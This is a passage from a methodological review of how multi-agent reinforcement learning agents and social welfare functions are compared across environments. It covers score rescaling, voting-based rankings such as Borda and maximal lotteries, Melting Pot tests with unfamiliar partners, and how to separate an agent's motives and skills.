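| Method | F | G | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of raw scores | 36 | 34 | F |
| Average after dividing by the best score in each environment | 0.78 | 0.97 | G |
| Geometric mean | 11.7 | 14.8 | G |
| Environments won | 1 | 2 | G |

The raw average favours F because its lead of 10 in the first environment outweighs G's leads of 2 in the others. This ranking is correct if all the scores count the same thing, such as apples of equal value, because F produces more of them. But if the scores count different things, such as apples, mined gold and clean river tiles, the first environment dominates only because its numbers are larger. Combining scores across environments raises the same problem as combining utilities across agents.

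Rescaling returns can also mislead. The protocol of Gorsane and colleagues sets the worst method's return in each task to 0 and the best one's to 1. With only two functions, the better one gets 1 and the other gets 0 however small the gap, so the average only counts wins. The result also depends on which other functions are included, because adding a third can change the worst or best return in a task and so change the first two functions' rescaled scores.

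| Function | Rescaled scores without H | Average | Rescaled scores with H | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1, 0.67, 0.67 | 0.78 |
| G | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| H | – | – | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.17 |

F now beats G, although neither function's results have changed. Using fixed reference points, such as the return of agents that act at random and the best return anyone has achieved, avoids this.

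The choice of environments matters at least as much as the arithmetic. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed published results for four learning methods on 14 maps of a StarCraft combat game. Across all 14 maps together, QMIX did better than VDN. On a seemingly balanced subset of two easy, two medium and two hard maps, the two methods performed equally well and VDN learned faster. Researchers should therefore fix the list of environments before seeing any results.

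### Letting environments vote

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) avoids rescaling by treating each environment as a voter that ranks the agents. Only the agents' order within each environment counts, so apples never have to be compared with gold. In the example, G ranks above F in two environments and below F in one.

The result still depends on the voting rule. A Condorcet winner is a candidate that beats every other in head-to-head votes, and some rules always select one if it exists. Other rules give points for each position, such as the Borda rule, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. With only F and G in the contest, G wins by 2 points to 1. If the researcher adds two variants of F that always rank just behind it, F gets 3, 2 and 2 points and G gets 0, 3 and 3, so F wins by 7 to 6. Comparisons of decision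 functions often include several functions with similar weights, so such a reversal could easily happen.

Lanctot and colleagues compared nine rules and recommend maximal lotteries. This rule assigns each candidate a probability so that a candidate drawn from the resulting lottery would, on average, do at least as well in head-to-head votes as one drawn from any other lottery. It selects Condorcet winners, and adding near-copies of a candidate doesn't distort its results. It also satisfies population consistency, which means that if two separate sets of environments produce the same winner, combining them doesn't change it. None of the other eight rules has all three properties.

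Maximal lotteries also reveal cycles. Suppose three environments rank the functions in these orders:

- sum, Nash welfare, maximin;
- Nash welfare, maximin, sum;
- maximin, sum, Nash welfare.

The sum beats Nash welfare, Nash welfare beats maximin, and maximin beats the sum, each by two votes to one. The lottery gives each a probability of one third, which is correct because none is best. Elo, the rating system from chess, would give all three the same rating, as if they were evenly matched in every pairing.

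No rule removes the problem entirely. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to benchmarks. With three or more candidates, no method of producing a full ranking can satisfy a set of reasonable conditions, one of which is that adding H must not change the order of F and G. But a theorem by Amartya Sen shows that majority voting avoids cycles for some sets of environments. If the number of environments is odd and none has ties, it is enough, for example, that every trio of functions includes one that never comes last. The cycle above couldn't arise if Nash welfare were never the worst of the three functions.

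*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) uses the Kemeny ranking as its standard. This is the order that agrees with as many head-to-head votes as possible, and *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) points out that it always puts a Condorcet winner first. However, the 2026 paper notes that finding the Kemeny ranking is impractical for more than 20 agents.

Different ranking rules often agree where the evidence is strong. Lanctot and colleagues used nine rules to rank eight learning programs on 54 Atari games. All nine put the same program first, and only one program changed its place relative to the others. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a contest for language-model agents. The ranking methods gave different orders for the full field but the same top three among six finalists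 that had all played one another.

The main weakness of voting is that it discards the size of each difference. A function that wins narrowly in two environments and badly harms the group in a third still wins by two votes to one. A lead produced by chance also counts as much as a real one, and Lanctot and colleagues leave the treatment of uncertainty to future work. One could repeat the vote on resampled training runs and report how often each function wins. Voting also doesn't settle which environments to include. Three of the nine SocialJax environments are versions of Commons Harvest, so a function that suits Harvest starts with a third of the votes.

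### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can come to depend on each other's habits, so a high return in training doesn't show how they will treat anyone else. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, designed the Melting Pot suite to test this. Agents may practise in an environment, but they meet the background players, which the researchers trained separately, only in the test. There are three kinds of test:

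- In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them.
- In visitor mode, the tested agents are the minority and have to fit in with the strangers' habits.
- In universalisation mode, copies of a single agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that agent.

The third test shows when a group relies on agents specializing in different roles. A group of two cleaners and four pickers may do well, but six copies of a picker would have no apples to pick because none of them would clean.

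Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of learner in 21 environments. Each kind had a selfish version and a prosocial version, which was trained on the group's average reward. Zero-sum games had no prosocial version. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In versions of the stag hunt and of a game where players prefer different meeting places, two of the three prosocial learners did about as well as selfish ones during training but close to random in the tests, because they had only met cooperators and defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

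The main score counts only the tested agents' payoffs. If a tested agent gives up 2 so that a background player gains 5, its score falls by 2 although the group gains 3. Prosocial agents looked better on a second measure, the background players' own return. Background players usually earned more with prosocial partners than with selfish ones, and their payoffs were usually no less equal. The exceptions were the cooking and chemistry games, where the prosocial agents had not learned the task and so made poor partners.

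In these results, agents trained on a common reward were often easy to exploit and were usually good partners for other agents. Leibo and colleagues tested no intermediate weights and trained each kind of agent only once per environment, so the results don't show that concern for others is a handicap in general.

### Same behaviour, different motives

Researchers who build an agent know its reward function, but those who see only its behaviour, as when estimating a language model's preferences, have to infer its motive. Several motives can fit the same behaviour. An agent might clean a river because it wants others to eat, dislikes being ahead, expects to eat more later or wants to look generous. The best way to distinguish these motives is to change something that would affect the agent's behaviour under only one of them.

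Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, compared two conditions with 120 people who played Clean Up in groups of five. In the first, every player had a different colour and could see how much each of the others had recently cleaned. In the second, the other players all looked alike and people saw only their own record. Groups cleaned more and collected more apples when players were identifiable.

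The same study trained agents with a concern for reputation. Besides its apples, each agent received

−α × max(c̄ − c, 0) − β × max(c − c̄, 0)

Here c is the agent's own recent cleaning and c̄ is the group's average. Since α was about 15 times β, cleaning less than average carried a much larger penalty than cleaning more than average. These agents also cleaned much more when they were identifiable. Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion and social value orientation wouldn't produce this effect, because those motives depend on how rewards are distributed and not on who receives them.

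The match with people is weaker evidence than it seems. In the anonymous condition, the researchers scrambled the agents' information about contributions, which the reputation reward depends on, so cleaning was almost certain to fall. The human version hid both the players' identities and the record of what others had done. People who clean only when they see others cleaning would therefore stop too, whether or not they care about reputation. Testing all four combinations of showing or hiding identities and contributions would separate the two explanations.

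The agents' method of cooperating is more informative because the reward didn't specify it. Both people and agents took turns cleaning instead of dividing the river into territories, and groups that took turns more earned more. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover because a player who sees a cleaner return to the orchard soon notices that the apples grow back more slowly. If so, the similarity supports the environment as a model of how people learn to coordinate, but provides little evidence about their motives.

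### Skill or concern?

A high return may also come from ability. An agent that moves efficiently and aims well will collect more apples regardless of how it weighs its neighbours' welfare. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, warn that such abilities contaminate the results of many multi-agent tests. They also distinguish sociability from social intelligence, since a generous agent can perform badly.

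The Melting Pot contest shows that high scores do not necessarily reflect cooperative ability. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond the high score*, 2025) analysed entries from its 23 teams, which the organisers had tested in 51 scenarios that no team had seen. They rated each scenario's demands, such as following a convention, and estimated each entry's abilities from how its results changed with those demands. Top entries were more likely to score well in scenarios that required no cooperative ability, and some lower-scoring entries showed stronger cooperative abilities. The winner had used hand-written rules tailored to particular environments.

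The accuracy of these estimates depends on the ratings of what each scenario demands, which Tešić and colleagues say need improvement. A simpler control is to give every decision function the same network and training time, then test each agent alone. In Clean Up, one could measure how many apples an agent picks when the river is already clean and how much pollution it removes when another agent picks the apples. If agents trained on one function do better in the group but not in these solo tests, individual skill probably doesn't explain their lead.

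### From chosen environments to the world

Researchers choose environments because they are well known, quick to run or likely to produce an interesting dilemma. A score across them therefore describes only those environments. As Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out, any overall measure of social performance depends on which environments and partners it includes and how much weight each gets.

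A function that beats another in all nine environments tested may still lose to it in others. If the nine were a random sample of all the environments of interest, the function could lose in as many as 28 per cent of the rest, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Nobody drew them at random, so this limit doesn't apply, and the share could be higher.

A researcher can improve on this by first describing the range of situations that matter, for example fisheries with 5 to 50 boats, slow or fast regrowth, and good or poor information about stocks. A program can then draw environments from that range, some for tuning and others for the final test. The conclusion would apply to fisheries within that range, and tests on a separate set of environments outside it would show how quickly the conclusion stops holding.

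Results are also harder to apply outside a simulation, because real welfare has to be estimated, while simulated payoffs are known exactly. Small errors can change the ranking. In the earlier example, allocation A has a higher sum than C, 21 to 20, but C has the higher sum if the third agent's true utilities are more than a third larger than estimated.

An experiment can test how errors in agents' welfare estimates affect the comparison by deliberately giving the agents wrong estimates and scoring them by the true payoffs. Reporting how large an error changes which decision function performs best would tell a designer how accurate welfare estimates must be for the result to be useful. Once the agents serve real people, the evaluator should measure welfare separately, for instance by asking those affected. If the evaluator reuses the agents' estimates, any error will distort the decisions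 and the score in the same direction, and the agents will appear to have done well.
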